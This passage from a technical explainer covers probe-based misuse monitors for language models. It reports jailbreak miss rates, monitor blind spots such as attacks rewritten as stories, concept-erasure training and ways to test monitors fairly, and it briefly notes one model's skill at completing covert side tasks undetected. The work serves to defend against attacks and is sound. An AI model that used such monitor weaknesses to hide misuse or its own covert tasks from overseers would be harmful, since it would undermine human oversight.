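This weighting helps because each label applies to a whole conversation, and a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the opening a low score. With this weighting, low-scoring tokens hardly count, so the probe can give low scores until harm appears, but any high score in a harmless conversation incurs a large penalty. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. On saved jailbreak attempts, a probe that read all the layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, while probes that read fewer layers missed more.

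In the full system, the probe sends suspicious conversations to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system blocks them. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier two-stage system that had no probe and had flagged 0.036% of traffic.

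In about 198,000 attempts by paid testers, the new system had one serious failure, compared with five in 569,000 attempts for the system without a probe. With so few failures, the difference in rates could easily be due to chance. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so it may still have relied partly on topic.

A second stage is especially useful for subtypes that the probe recognises poorly. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on some subtype, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width. If the probe had to block requests on its own and could flag only 0.05% of harmless ones, it would catch about 10% of that subtype. If it could instead send 5.5% of harmless requests to a second stage, it would also send about 66% of the subtype. The remaining third would never reach the second stage, so improving that stage would not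 help catch them.

Both companies also made the problem easier by choosing a narrow category of misuse, which is likely to have fewer subtypes than harm in general. Neither system is meant to detect deception by the model itself, a task for which a second stage that reads text may be less reliable. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its extended thinking and at completing covert side tasks undetected. It considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

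### Concept concentration

Another option is to keep the probe linear and change the model. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* (ICML 2026) trains a model to identify the unsafe concepts in a request before responding. This is meant to gather harmful content into a few directions, where a linear method can remove it.

The argument for this begins with the claim that faithful removal is infeasible in the general non-linear case. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) state it as a theorem in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, an earlier version of the paper. According to the theorem, of all the edits that leave nothing about a concept readable from the activations, the one that changes the activations least, by average squared distance, moves them all to a single point. Erasing the concept completely would then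 either erase everything else too or distort the activations even more.

The theorem is false as stated, and the earlier example of striped animals is a counterexample. Tiger and zebra are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and lion and cow are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we set the second coordinate to zero, tiger and lion both move to (1, 0), while zebra and cow both move to (−1, 0). No probe of any kind can then tell striped animals from plain ones, but a probe can still tell predators from grazers. Each animal moves a squared distance of 1, compared with 2 if we had moved them all to the centre.

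The proof wrongly assumes that if an edited activation is independent of the concept, it must be constant once we know whether the concept is present. A striped animal's edited activation, for example, can be either (1, 0) or (−1, 0).

Non-linear removal can still be difficult and can damage other concepts. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) could stop a particular kind of non-linear classifier from detecting a concept in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, but other kinds could still detect it. Avitan (2026) points out in *MANCE* that activations contain many concepts correlated with the target, so removing the target risks damaging them. Avitan's method reduces the damage by keeping the edited activations close to ones that occur naturally. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions under which perfect non-linear removal is possible.

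The training method may be useful even though the theorem fails. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the model's training replies so that each began with reasoning about the request, a list of the concepts involved and a check for unsafe ones. They then used two existing techniques, LoFiT and ReFT, to learn small edits to the model's activations from either the original or the rewritten data. The table shows the average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak.

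| Model and technique | Original data | Rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoFiT | 44.9% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReFT | 44.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoFiT | 40.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ReFT | 39.5% | 20.6% |

Llama's average score on maths and coding tests hardly changed, and Qwen refused fewer harmless requests than before (21.2% instead of 32.8%).

Much of the improvement may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of how the geometry changes. Training with LoFiT on another dataset of safety reasoning lowered the jailbreak rate to 17.1% in Llama and 18.6% in Qwen. Replacing the specific concepts in the rewritten data with a generic phrase made every kind of jailbreak more successful, so naming the concepts also seems to help. But the direct evidence that harmful content became easier to separate consists of two-dimensional plots of the activations. Yang and colleagues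 did not measure whether a linear probe worked better after training.

One could test concept concentration as a probe design by training the same kind of linear probe on the model before and after the change, leaving some kinds of harm out of both the rewritten data and the probe's training set. Concept concentration takes more work than the other designs because it requires retraining the model and then refitting any probes already in use.

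### Testing a design

Leaving out one subtype at a time is a fair test of any of these designs only if the subtype is missing from every part of the monitor. With several probes joined by "or", the developer has to remove the probe for that subtype. With persona coordinates, the developer has to remove the characters who behave in that way. The developer also can't use the subtype to choose layers, pooling methods or thresholds.

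Kramár and colleagues' experiment is a partial example. They left long attacks, known jailbreaks and attacks rewritten as stories out of both the training data and the data they used to set thresholds. But these are different ways to present a request for help with a cyberattack, not different kinds of cyberattack. A test of subtypes might leave out all requests about ransomware and then check whether the probe detects them.

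Developers should set the threshold using traffic like the traffic the monitor will face, including long prompts and harmless requests on dangerous subjects. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, the linear probe with a moving average flagged 1.0% of short ordinary prompts but 13.6% of long ones. A developer who set the threshold on short prompts would have badly underestimated the number of false alarms. If a system has several probes or stages, the false-alarm rate that matters is the rate for the whole system.

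The report should give the result for the worst subtype alongside the average. The probe with attention windows had a weighted error of 2.6% but missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories. The average depends on how many examples of each subtype are in the test and how much weight each subtype gets, but an attacker can choose whichever subtype works best.

The lowest detection rate measured across subtypes will usually be somewhat below the true rate for that subtype. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of each of 16 subtypes and the test contains 50 examples of each. By chance alone, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 82%. The developer should therefore retest the worst subtype on new examples. If the developer uses the leave-one-out results to choose between designs, the final test needs subtypes that were not used in that choice.
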